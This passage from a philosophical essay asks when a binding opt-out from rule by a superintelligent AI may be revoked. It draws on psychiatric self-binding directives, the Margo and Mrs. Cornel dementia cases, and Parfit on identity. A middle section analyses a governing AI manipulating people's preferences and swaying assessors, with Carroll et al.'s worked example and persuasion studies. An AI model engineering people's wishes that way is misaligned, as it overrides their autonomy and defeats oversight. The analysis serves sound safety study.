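Of the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote, "I don't want anyone to listen to me when I am unwell." Of the 65 opponents, 40% said that their thinking when ill was valid. One enjoyed mania, got a lot done while manic, and did not expect any psychiatrist to believe this. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." About half of the opponents had practical worries, such as changing their minds and forgetting to update the document.

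Doctors had detained 36% of the supporters at some point, compared with 25% of the opponents. The survey is therefore good evidence that many people who have experienced mania and detention want to bind themselves, and it documents their reasons in detail.

The survey cannot show what proportion of all people with bipolar disorder agree with self-binding. People interested in advance planning were more likely to answer, and the 565 respondents were mostly white British, female and well educated. The wording of the question may also have encouraged agreement. Respondents first read that some people think self-binding is a good idea, and the question was about respecting a care plan that the person no longer agrees with, with no mention of force. The survey also cannot determine whose thinking was distorted, because supporters and opponents were both looking back on their own illness and judged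 it differently.

Gergel and colleagues see the answers as support for directives that apply only after a loss of capacity, since most respondents cited their impaired thinking as the reason to overrule them. Only 12 people worried about doctors acting while a patient could still decide. But the question was about "an episode of illness", so respondents had little reason to think about a competent person in the first days of a relapse. The survey therefore does little to settle the dispute with Standing and Lawlor.

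In psychiatry, supporters and opponents of self-binding directives can both have what they want, because nobody has to write one. The person who enjoyed mania can decline. A rule that made every AI opt-out binding would remove that choice.

### Jessica's two opinions

In their 2026 case report, Stephenson and colleagues follow a woman with bipolar disorder, whom they call Jessica, before, during and after an episode. She was a widow in her fifties with two dependent children and had lived with the disorder for several decades. She had been in hospital four times, once involuntarily. She wanted a directive because she was about to start a new job and earlier episodes had badly damaged her career and relationships.

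Jessica knew that mania changed what mattered to her. Doctors often prescribed olanzapine for it, but the drug made her gain weight. When manic, she would stop taking it because she cared more about her weight than about calming down. In her directive, she advised against olanzapine and named other drugs she was more likely to accept. She also listed her signs of mania, which included overspending, not sleeping and inviting strangers into her life, and wrote that she needed to be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic". When an interviewer asked what professionals should do if she later contradicted the directive, she said they should follow the plan she had made when well.

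She finished the directive in August 2021, after her doctors postponed a drafting meeting because she was depressed. In the later crisis, she at first accepted the directive and was willing to make a plan with the staff, but she rejected it as her mania grew. She said she had written it while depressed, so the staff should disregard it and listen to what she wanted now.

The objection was clever and partly true. The directive would have been invalid if she had lacked capacity when she wrote it. But it included a note in her own words saying that she had been depressed and was now thinking more clearly. It also included a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity from when she wrote the directive, and her description of how she behaved when she lost capacity. The clinicians who used it had little difficulty deciding that it was valid, and doctors detained her late in 2022.

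Jessica's objection was about the past, so the staff could check it against a record. If she had said that she now valued her freedom more than her job, they would have had no record to check and would have had to rely on the signs of mania. A healthy person making the same argument would not show those signs.

Almost a year after her detention, Jessica had recovered and again endorsed the directive. She said that when ill she could argue against things she had agreed to when well. She kept the self-binding part but asked that the police attend future assessments only if necessary, because the number of people coming into her home had frightened her.

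At least 13 professionals dealt with Jessica on the way to her detention, and only two used her directive. Both were psychiatrists from a team whose members had worked on the pilot project. This is a single case, which the researchers chose partly because Jessica was keen to publish her story. Her doctors could also have detained her under ordinary mental health law, so nobody can tell how much difference the directive made.

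### Approval after recovery

Jessica's later approval fits what psychiatrists call the "thank you" theory. As Stephenson and colleagues describe it, coercion can be justified if the person needed treatment, lost capacity and, after regaining it, approved of what the doctors had done. In some studies a majority of patients gave such approval, although the results vary between countries and with patients' circumstances.

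One problem with the theory is that doctors have to act before they know whether the patient will thank them, and some patients never do. Stephenson and colleagues point out that the theory has lacked a "prospective limb", meaning some form of permission beforehand. A self-binding directive can provide that permission. Jessica refused treatment during her episode, but she had asked for compulsory treatment beforehand and approved of it afterwards.

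That is stronger evidence than thanks alone, because she had wanted the treatment before anyone imposed it. But it still depends on recovery. Jessica's opinion in October 2023 could confirm her directive because she was in much the same condition when she gave it as when she wrote the directive. Someone who has changed their religion or politics has no earlier condition to recover, and an assessor who waited for the man to return to his old beliefs would be treating his new ones as an illness. Approval is also poor evidence if the AI may have produced it.

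### The Anchoring Problem

An AI that knew a person well would have a similar problem even if it only gave advice. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses AI advisers that help people live by their own values. Such an adviser would keep one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to become, and suggest ways to bring the two closer. The user's hopes may change over time, and Lang calls the difficulty of deciding whether to follow such changes the Anchoring Problem. An adviser "drops anchor" if it sticks to the values the user started with, and "chases the horizon" if it adopts whatever the user now says.

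For example, a lapsed vegetarian asks an adviser whether to eat a meat dish his host has offered. The adviser reminds him that he hopes to be vegetarian, and he replies that he has no such hope. Lang sees three possible explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood him from the start, his values may have changed, or he may still hold his old values and be denying it. In the last case, he may not know himself well, or he may be making excuses for weakness of will (akrasia).

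If he says he has *never* cared about vegetarianism, that suggests a mistake in the model, while saying he *no longer* cares suggests a real change. Neither answer settles the matter, because someone making excuses could say the same things.

Lang therefore proposes a dialogue, which he calls co-reasoning. Suppose a man believes in doing whatever produces the most good overall. His adviser says he should give away much of his money, and he answers that the theory is too demanding. The adviser could ask whether he used to believe the theory, what he felt when he heard the advice, and whether he has ever lived up to a belief that seemed too demanding before. He would need to explain a sudden, large and poorly motivated change more fully than a small one with a clear cause. He would not have to prove that his new values were right, only that they had changed. The adviser also has to explain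 any doubts it raises.

If the man feels that he has betrayed himself, he probably still holds the old value. He has probably given it up if it now seems foreign to him. Lang notes an exception in Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, but whose guilt comes from an outlook he would do well to leave behind. When the evidence is unclear, the adviser should leave its models as they are and wait for more evidence.

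This kind of dialogue suits weakness of will better than mania. The lapsed vegetarian can still feel the pull of his old reasons, so a reminder may help. Gergel and Owen think comparisons with ordinary temptation misrepresent mania, because a manic patient cannot recall their usual priorities in a way that would hold them back. The woman with the sick child could take part in Lang's dialogue, which might help her notice that she is asking out of exhaustion.

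Lang does not allow the adviser to veto or coerce, so the vegetarian can eat the meat even if the adviser refuses to revise its model of him. If an assessor applied the same default to a binding opt-out, the person would stay bound whenever the evidence was unclear. A burden of proof that does little harm in advice could then deprive someone of years of the life they wanted.

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that the two sides of such a dialogue are unequal, because an adviser with perfect recall can tell the user that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions" and dismiss today's view as an outlier. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2026), Lang replies that so much evidence *should* be hard to resist, and would be just as hard to resist if it came from thirty friends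 and relatives or from the person's own diary.

Lang is right about evidence of what the person used to value, but that evidence is a poor guide to whether a new view will last, because even a lasting change looks like an outlier on its first day. Both neighbours could have stated their old opinion 132 times before changing their minds. The assessor would learn more from how often the person had previously dropped that opinion and returned to it.

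Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula, gives a rough estimate of how likely a change of mind is to pass, based on a short record. If something has happened s times out of n, the rule puts the chance that it will happen next time at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Suppose P has returned to his usual views after each of twenty episodes. The chance that he will do so after the next one is 21 ÷ 22, or about 95%. For someone with no earlier episodes, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2, which reflects only the lack of a record. The rule also assumes that all the episodes are of the same kind, which is plausible for mania but much less so when someone reconsiders an opt-out for different reasons over a lifetime.

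### A healthy person who simply disagrees

The table applies the tests to the two neighbours. Both are well, and neither has asked to cancel the opt-out before.

| Test | The woman with a sick child | The man who gave up his beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | She passes | He passes |
| Personal warning signs | Useful only if she predicted this kind of strain when she signed | He has none |
| Earlier episodes | None | None |
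| Approval afterwards | By spring she may be glad that the assessor refused | He would probably go on objecting |
| Competence compared with the day of signing | Perhaps lower, because she is exhausted | Perhaps higher, because he has watched how his friends live |
| Reasoned reconsideration | She may have thought about it for only a few days | He can describe years of it |

Capacity still matters, since an assessor should not act on a request that someone makes while delirious. Whether each of the two neighbours later approved of being refused would show whose change of mind was passing, but the assessor would learn this only after refusing them both.

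Standing and Lawlor's idea that competence comes in degrees applies well to AI opt-outs. They use it to defend the earlier choice, because illness makes their patients less competent later on. The man, however, signed his opt-out when nobody knew what living under the AI was like, and he now knows far more. If competence includes understanding, he is more competent now than when he signed, which favours releasing him. But it would be hard to compare his competence fairly across ten years unless somebody recorded what he understood when he signed.

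Their other conditions would rule out binding either neighbour. They allow a contract only for people who have relapsed before, and only for a treatment those people have already tried and found effective. They admit this may seem unfair to someone who fears a first relapse. Nobody making a first choice about AI rule could meet either condition.

Reasoned reconsideration depends least on illness, so an assessor could use it with healthy people. A calm request made outside a crisis is the equivalent of Jack's appointment. But the test favours people who are good at explaining themselves. Some people lose their faith or come to trust a neighbour without being able to say why, and the change lasts for the rest of their lives. A person in a passing state of mind can also argue very well, as Jessica did.

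An AI might predict whether a new preference would last. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI cannot make a transformative choice rational, because it cannot supply the missing knowledge of which option would be better for the person. Predicting that the woman will return to her old view by spring is more modest, since it requires no judgement about which life is better for her. The prediction would need evidence from many people in her position, and that evidence would not exist in the first years of AI rule. It would also have to come from a source other than the AI she was asking to join.

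An assessor who cannot predict whether a change of mind will last can wait and see whether the person asks again. This is the most direct test, and it works for people who cannot explain themselves. How much harm the wait does depends on why the person is asking. A manic patient's reasons for refusing treatment usually disappear with the mania, because the illness produced them. The woman may want the AI's help because it could treat her child. By spring the child may have recovered or died, and she may have gone back to her old view of AI rule. Her wish would then have been a passing one, but by making her wait, the assessor would have denied her help when she needed it.

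## When the governing AI can influence the wish to revoke

All the tests for a genuine change of mind assume that whoever applies them had no part in causing the change. Ulysses' crew meet that condition because they only keep him tied to the mast, while the Sirens' song makes him want to be released. Under superintelligent governance, a single AI could shape a person's wishes, decide whether those wishes were genuine and enforce its own decision. Even without intending to, an AI that runs someone's clinic, answers their questions and advises their friends will probably change what they want.

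A capacity test offers little protection, because persuasion doesn't reduce people's ability to understand and weigh a decision. An AI that has read a person's list of warning signs can avoid triggering any of them. Earlier episodes are a poor guide if the AI influenced those too. People under the AI's influence may even pass the test of reasoned reconsideration more easily, because the AI can supply better reasons than most people would think of alone. Waiting to see whether a request recurs works only if the influence stops in the meantime.

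The AI's influence most weakens later approval as evidence that joining was right. Jessica endorsed her directive after her mania ended, but someone the AI has talked into joining remains under the influence that changed their mind. They might thank the AI for the rest of their life whether or not joining was good for them.

People already sometimes approve of influence that works against them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them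 and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They could regret it because they saw the results in their own lives, which Claude did not control.

An AI could also prevent the wish to leave from arising, in which case no assessor would hear about it. The danger is greater for people who have opted in, because they deal with the AI every day, while someone who has opted out may encounter it mainly through friends and the news.

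### Which preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with something close to a Ulysses contract. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

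Most methods for training AI assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. In the model that Carroll and colleagues propose, the reward function can change and the AI can change it. At each step t, the world is in a state sₜ and the person is in a cognitive state θₜ, which covers everything that affects their judgement, including beliefs and emotions. When the AI takes an action aₜ, both states may change, with probabilities given by

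T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, so the same step can score differently under two states. The model does not determine which state's reward function should be used.

Suppose a woman has opted out. The AI can leave her alone for two years, or it can spend the first year winning her over and admit her in the second, when she asks to join. The table gives invented values for each kind of year.

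| Kind of year | Value by her original preferences | Value by her changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Outside, left alone | +2 | 0 |
| Outside, while the AI works on her | −1 | +1 |
| Under the AI's rule | −4 | +6 |

Suppose also that her idealized self would enjoy life under the AI (+6 a year), enjoy life outside it only slightly (+1) and hate being influenced by it (−10). The four ways of judging then disagree.

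| Preferences that do the judging | Leaving her alone | Winning her over | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 2 + 2 = 4 | −1 − 4 = −5 | Leave her alone |
| Current in each year | 2 + 2 = 4 | −1 + 6 = 5 | Win her over |
| Final | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 6 = 7 | Win her over |
| Privileged (her idealized self) | 1 + 1 = 2 | −10 + 6 = −4 | Leave her alone |

Judging by current preferences gives the AI a reason to change them, even though the standard sounds respectful. The AI accepts one bad year to gain a good one, and over ten years it would total 20 by leaving her alone and 53 by winning her over. Carroll and colleagues prove something similar for a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent. An AI that maximizes current preferences and plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change if the changed person would on average be better satisfied.

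Judging the AI by the person's final preferences is a mathematical version of judging it by her later approval. This standard favours the AI's campaign even more strongly, because by the end she is glad the AI spent a year influencing her. Carroll and colleagues think that the standard gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people, and that the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers, comes close to applying it.

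Using her initial preferences protects her from the campaign, but it also holds her to the opt-out if she changes her mind on her own. In that case, by her initial preferences, admitting her in the second year scores 2 − 4 = −2 and keeping her out scores 4. By her current preferences, admitting her scores 2 + 6 = 8 and keeping her out scores 2. A rule based on initial preferences would therefore bind the neighbour who slowly gave up his beliefs.

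It would not even stop all influence. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable. An AI that enforced an opt-in because of someone's early enthusiasm could do the same.

Carroll and colleagues list CEV under privileged preferences. Choosing the right preferences is difficult, and small differences can reverse the verdict. If the woman's idealized self rated the campaign −2 instead of −10, for example, winning her over would score 4, against 2 for the alternative.

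Carroll and colleagues examine four further standards. The first uses the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. The second uses the person's current preferences but forbids the AI to alter how they develop. Under the third, the AI looks only one step ahead, so it can still use tricks that work immediately, such as clickbait. Under the fourth, the AI acts only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to hold. In the example, the AI could never admit the woman, even if she had changed her mind on her own, because admission would always be worse than inaction according to her original preferences. They conclude that all eight standards either reward unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be very useful.

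An assessor needs to know whether she would have asked to join anyway, and the comparison with inaction comes closest to answering that. But it is hard to apply to a government. If all her friends already live under the AI, nobody can say what she would think in a world without it.

### Limiting how much an AI may change people

According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms (2026)*, the question has since moved from which preferences an AI should satisfy to how far it may shape them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose several limits. One requires that the person should endorse the outcome when they look back on it. On its own this has the same flaw as judging by final preferences, so much depends on a second limit, which caps the AI's influence:

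Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) is the distance at time t between the preferences expected under the AI and those expected under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. δ limits the distance at any one time, and B limits the total over time.

Because the budget adds up the distance at every step, lasting influence uses more of it than passing influence. A shift of one unit that persists for ten years uses 10, while a shift of five units that disappears after a year uses 5. This is useful for revocation, where lasting engineered changes are the hardest to detect. But Kanwal and Tran do not specify the units, the limits or the baseline. They also point out that comparison with non-intervention works badly when a person was already heading toward harm, such as addiction.

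### How far conversational AI moves opinions

A single conversation with an AI can shift people's opinions considerably. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Models that relied on facts and evidence shifted opinions by an average of about 11 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

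Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

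Asking to revoke an opt-out is an action as well as an opinion, and persuasion affects actions and opinions differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, whom AI models urged to support real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathized. An AI might therefore get a wavering person to sign a revocation form without changing what they believe, so an assessor should not treat the signature as proof that the person's beliefs have changed.

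Covert persuasion in everyday use has been much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary use. For some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument. People who used the chatbot in ways that gave it more openings encountered the argument over twice as often, but their opinions changed no more, perhaps because each mention was so brief.

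Chatbots may affect people's values differently from their opinions about policy. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values (2026)*, short conversations with a persuasive chatbot made people judge wrongdoing more leniently or more strictly, and the effect grew over at least two weeks. *Deflecting the Value Compass (2026)*, a study of 200 adults, found that value priorities shifted temporarily towards a personal focus after conversations with chatbots introduced only as thinking partners. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen (2026)*, a 28-day randomized trial, found that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen to receive it.

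People also change their answers when no AI is trying to persuade them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. An assessor who blamed the AI for every reversal would often be wrong.

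These experiments suggest that a single attempt at persuasion by an AI usually changes people's views only temporarily, but they are a weaker guide to the effects of years of contact with a government. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot restrained instructions, and it struggled to find openings. An AI that already managed someone's money and health would have openings throughout the day. On the other hand, they chose basic income as the topic because few Americans hold firm views on it, and many people would presumably feel more strongly about who governs them.

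### Who counts as captured

Chang wants designers of AI systems to refuse some future requests for revision and sets conditions for those they should grant. A revision must be properly authorized and reversible, someone must be accountable for it, and it must not come from a person or institution captured by its environment. Chang illustrates capture with an employee who finds that their employer is defrauding the public. The chain of command forbids disclosure, but formal authority is not enough when the institution has become part of the wrongdoing.

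A person could apply the same idea to herself by making her opt-out revocable unless the AI had induced her request to revoke it. This would distinguish changes of mind by their cause, which tests of capacity and duration do not do. The neighbour who gave up his beliefs could join, provided he had reached his new view independently.

Anyone who disagrees can be called "captured." Opponents of the AI can say that it has unduly influenced the people who want to join, and the AI can reply that those who want to leave were swayed by frightened relatives. Neither side needs any evidence beyond the disagreement itself, and denying the charge sounds like a sign of capture. A fraudulent employer would no doubt say that outsiders had manipulated the whistleblower. Chang concedes that legitimate authority is hard to identify in a captured institution, and has not yet tested the framework empirically.

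The charge is more credible if the accuser must name a particular influence, say when it acted and state what would prove them wrong. "She discussed her opt-out with the AI for forty hours in June" meets that standard, while "nobody in her right mind would join" does not. Even then, the evidence shows only that the AI influenced her. Teachers and friends influence many of people's best opinions, and Carroll and colleagues note that a tutor or a therapy chatbot would be useless if it changed nobody.

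### Four remedies

The nearest equivalent to the crew's wax is an assessor whom the AI does not appoint, pay or advise. Formal independence would not help much if the assessor also talked to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with expert persuaders, warn that an AI with bad aims could sway the people who audit it. Written submissions from the AI are safer, since their 2025 experiments found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. But the assessor, unlike Ulysses' crew, has to listen to the person, who may repeat arguments learned from the AI. An assessor who depends on the AI for medical care may also hesitate to rule against it, and one who has opted out may find it hard to believe that a sane person would join.

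Limiting contact can directly reduce the AI's influence. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI reply at human speed and length, with about 50 words every minute and a half, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters. It was still as persuasive as they were, so slow contact is not harmless. Ending contact completely would not erase all the effects of earlier conversations, and a patient whose treatment the AI manages would lose that treatment. A ban would also stop people from finding out what the AI could do for them, which would help a family that wanted to keep a member from joining.

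Limits on conversation also wouldn't cover how the AI presents the choice. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes how setting a default, or asking people what they reject instead of what they accept, can steer them without removing any option. Koralus fears that, at the scale of AI, such steering could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism", but also notes that large framing effects are hard to find and that one analysis found no evidence that such nudges work after correcting for publication bias. Still, it would be prudent for someone other than the AI to design the revocation form.

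Records of influence would let an assessor see what the AI had told the person. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to show up in a chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could detect it by asking the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers change. But a governing AI can also persuade through its actions. It might give a doubter's neighbours excellent care and let her draw her own conclusions, and a transcript would contain nothing suspicious.

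A record also cannot show what she would have wanted without the AI's influence. A randomized comparison could estimate this for a population. Suppose the AI had to avoid the subject of opt-outs with a randomly chosen group, and 4% of them asked to revoke theirs within a year, against 16% of everyone else. If the AI's influence prompted requests but never prevented any, it would have caused about three quarters of the requests in the second group. The assessor would not know which ones, and refusing them all would wrong the quarter who would have asked anyway.

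The fourth remedy is a presumption against changes that favour the AI. Leaving its rule would be easy, while joining after an opt-out would require strong evidence that the person decided independently. This is sound because a person the assessor wrongly lets in may never ask to leave, whereas someone wrongly kept out can ask again.

The presumption depends on people knowing which choices favour the AI. The AI might want its most troublesome critics to leave, in which case easy exits would serve it well. The presumption also doesn't account for pressure from other people to stay out or leave. And if the AI governed as well as its supporters hope, more and more people would have good reasons to join, so the presumption would mostly obstruct people who had honestly changed their minds.

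## When the later person is very different from the one who chose

Some people who honestly change their minds will have changed in most other ways too. Suppose a woman signs a binding opt-out at thirty and asks to cancel it at ninety. By then she has lost her religion, outlived the friends who signed with her and forgotten most of the arguments that persuaded her. Even if an assessor is certain that the AI had no part in her change of mind and that her new view will last, the assessor still has to explain why a thirty-year-old's decision should count against her.

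Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in cases of dementia, where the patient may have little in common psychologically with the person who wrote the advance directive.

### Margo's directive

The best-known example is Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student remembered as "undeniably one of the happiest people I have ever known". In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that she had signed a directive, while competent, refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. In his example, she enjoys her days and no longer remembers the directive when she catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. Dworkin thinks her doctors should follow the directive and let her die.

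This answer rests on a distinction that Wijsbek and Nys (2022) explain in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*. Experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, while critical interests are in whatever gives a person's life meaning by their own standards, such as a friendship or a project. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, gives a casual game of golf as an example of an experiential interest, since people who don't enjoy golf lose nothing by not playing. But people whose critical interests go unmet are worse off, even if they never find out. Dworkin counts Margo's wish not to end her life in dementia as a critical interest. He thinks it is still her most important interest although she has forgotten it, and that critical interests should always take priority over experiential ones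 when the two conflict.

An earlier article, *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986), explains why a past choice should have any authority. One reason to let people choose for themselves is that they usually know best what is good for them. That reason gives old directives little weight, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. Dworkin prefers a second reason, that autonomy lets people shape their whole lives by their own values, wisely or not. A person's last years are part of that whole, so the person may decide, while still competent, what happens in them.

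Dworkin also limits this authority, and for AI opt-outs the limits matter more than the principle. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a Ulysses contract refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he is competent when he begs, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow, because his plea is a new exercise of autonomy. If he is deranged when he begs, they should withhold it, because he has lost the ability to overrule his earlier decision.

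Dworkin, the leading defender of precedent autonomy, would therefore release a competent person from an earlier choice even when the change of mind is certain to be temporary. On his view, both neighbours could come under the AI's rule by asking, including the woman with the sick child. An argument for holding her to her opt-out would need a different basis.

He adds that the person must have made a decision with the later circumstances in mind. Showing that refusing treatment would have suited their character is not enough, because respecting autonomy means letting people build their own lives rather than building the most consistent life for them. If a man lost capacity without ever choosing for or against AI rule, an AI could study his habits and conclude that he would have opted in. It might then argue that joining was in his interests, but it could not appeal to his precedent autonomy.

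### What Margo can still care about

Rebecca Dresser, another legal scholar, objects that a decision about Margo can affect only her present and future. It is unfortunate if her past wishes go unfulfilled, but nobody can now improve her past. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten the death of a patient who can still enjoy and take part in life. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* divides her case against Dworkin into an epistemic objection and a moral one.

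Dworkin could answer that people often satisfy past interests. After a sailor dies, for example, his friends can, for his sake, look after the wooden boat he loved. The example shows that past wishes can still matter, but honouring the sailor's requires little sacrifice, whereas following Margo's directive would end a life she enjoys.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's assumption that someone with serious dementia can no longer form critical interests or act autonomously. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, separates two abilities that Dworkin combines, holding values and acting on them in a complicated world. Dementia can destroy the ability to act on values long before it destroys the ability to hold them.

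For example, a woman may have prized her independence so highly that she refused in advance to live with Alzheimer's. In the middle stages of the disease, she no longer cares about independence but loves her family, though her short-term memory is too poor for her to organize a visit to them. Dworkin would follow her old value because she can't run her own life. Jaworska would follow her present one and leave her carers to work out how she can live by it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin sets an even lower standard, under which a patient's present wishes have authority as long as she can still make choices at all.

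This disagreement is partly about facts, because carers would have to find out whether Margo values anything or merely enjoys things, and the two can look alike from outside. Jaworska's distinction would also be useful under AI rule. Suppose a man with moderate dementia opted out years ago, and his daughter now lives in a town where the AI provides all the care. If he still loves her and wants to be near her, Jaworska's view would let him move, even though he couldn't plan the move or explain why he once refused AI care.

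### A Dutch doctor and an old directive

Dutch courts have had to decide what a doctor may do when an old directive seems to conflict with a patient's present behaviour. Dutch law lets a written request for euthanasia replace a spoken one if the patient can no longer express their will. The test case concerned a 74-year-old woman whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs. Cornel.

Mrs. Cornel's mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia. After doctors diagnosed Mrs. Cornel with Alzheimer's in 2012, she asked in writing for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband, but while she was "still passably conscious". In 2015 she changed this to "when I deem the time is right". She also signed a standard clause accepting the risk that a doctor might act on a request she would by then have withdrawn.

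In March 2016 she went into a nursing home. She cried often and wandered the corridors at night, banging on doors looking for her husband. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when her geriatrician, Marinou Arends, asked whether to help her die, she looked bewildered and said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times in all, and the woman never said yes.

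Two independent doctors, the staff and the family agreed that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably and that her directive applied. Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. While Arends was injecting the next drug, Mrs. Cornel half rose. Wijsbek and Nys write that her son-in-law gently laid her back, but DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that he pushed her down. Arends took the movement for a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

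Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, report that a review committee and a disciplinary court both criticized Arends, mainly because of the directive's wording but also because she had not discussed it with her patient. Prosecutors then charged her and, according to Medical Xpress (2020), argued that there were signs the patient might have changed her mind. A district court acquitted Arends in 2019, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020.

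The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) held that a doctor may follow an old request if it specifically covers advanced dementia, and may interpret its wording in light of other evidence of what the patient intended. However, the doctor must not go ahead if the patient's words or behaviour show that their condition does not match the situation described in the request. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement.

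The ruling supports Dworkin less than it may seem to. A patient as happy as Margo would not meet the requirement of unbearable suffering, whatever she had written. Wijsbek and Nys, who defend the ruling, point out that Mrs. Cornel's critical and experiential interests did not conflict, because she was living the life she had dreaded and was miserable. The law also permits doctors to act on these requests but never obliges them to.

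The court's treatment of her answers to Arends is harder to accept. Wijsbek and Nys think it made no sense to ask her, since she did not understand what euthanasia was and could not recognize herself in a mirror. But if she understood too little to refuse euthanasia, she could not ask for it either, so her twenty requests a day can count only as signs of distress. Wijsbek and Nys accept this, and still admit that killing a conscious woman who does not know what is about to happen "smacks of murder".

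Coers, Ronde and colleagues (2026), in *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, interviewed doctors, nurses and relatives about 14 cases, seven of which ended in euthanasia. Some doctors regarded a directive as decisive if the patient had repeated it for years, while others treated it as evidence that the wish had persisted. One family doctor said that by the time a directive applies, patients are "different people with different ideas". In another case, doctors turned down a request partly because the man still danced, although his wife described constant falls and nights of anguished shouting. Only two of the seven patients who received euthanasia had lost capacity entirely. The sample is small and came through doctors who volunteered, but it suggests that few of them will act on a written directive alone. In 2023, the Dutch review committees received only nine reports of euthanasia based on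 directives in advanced dementia.

The court's rule about mismatched conditions would also suit AI opt-outs. Suppose a man wrote that no AI should ever look after him, because he imagined lying alone in a ward full of machines. He now has dementia and lives happily in a busy house where an AI manages his medicines and his grandchildren visit every day. An assessor could let him stay because this is not the situation he was refusing, without deciding that his present self outranks his earlier one.

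### Whether it is the same person

The argument so far has assumed that Margo and the woman who signed the directive are the same person. Dworkin admits that many of his conclusions would fail if they were not. The most influential reason to doubt that they are comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) presents it in a form that applies to any long life.

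He starts with the direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a character trait. He calls these links connectedness, and there can be more or fewer of them. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links. A woman of ninety may remember nothing of a particular day when she was thirty, but the chain is unbroken if on every day since then she remembered the day before.

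Parfit then considers the view that a person's survival involves only these relations and the continuity of the body, and he regards the body's continuity as morally trivial. He compares this with the survival of a nation. Once historians know which people and institutions lasted through the Norman Conquest, there is nothing more to learn about whether England survived. On this view, if psychological links to the past come in degrees, so does being the same person.

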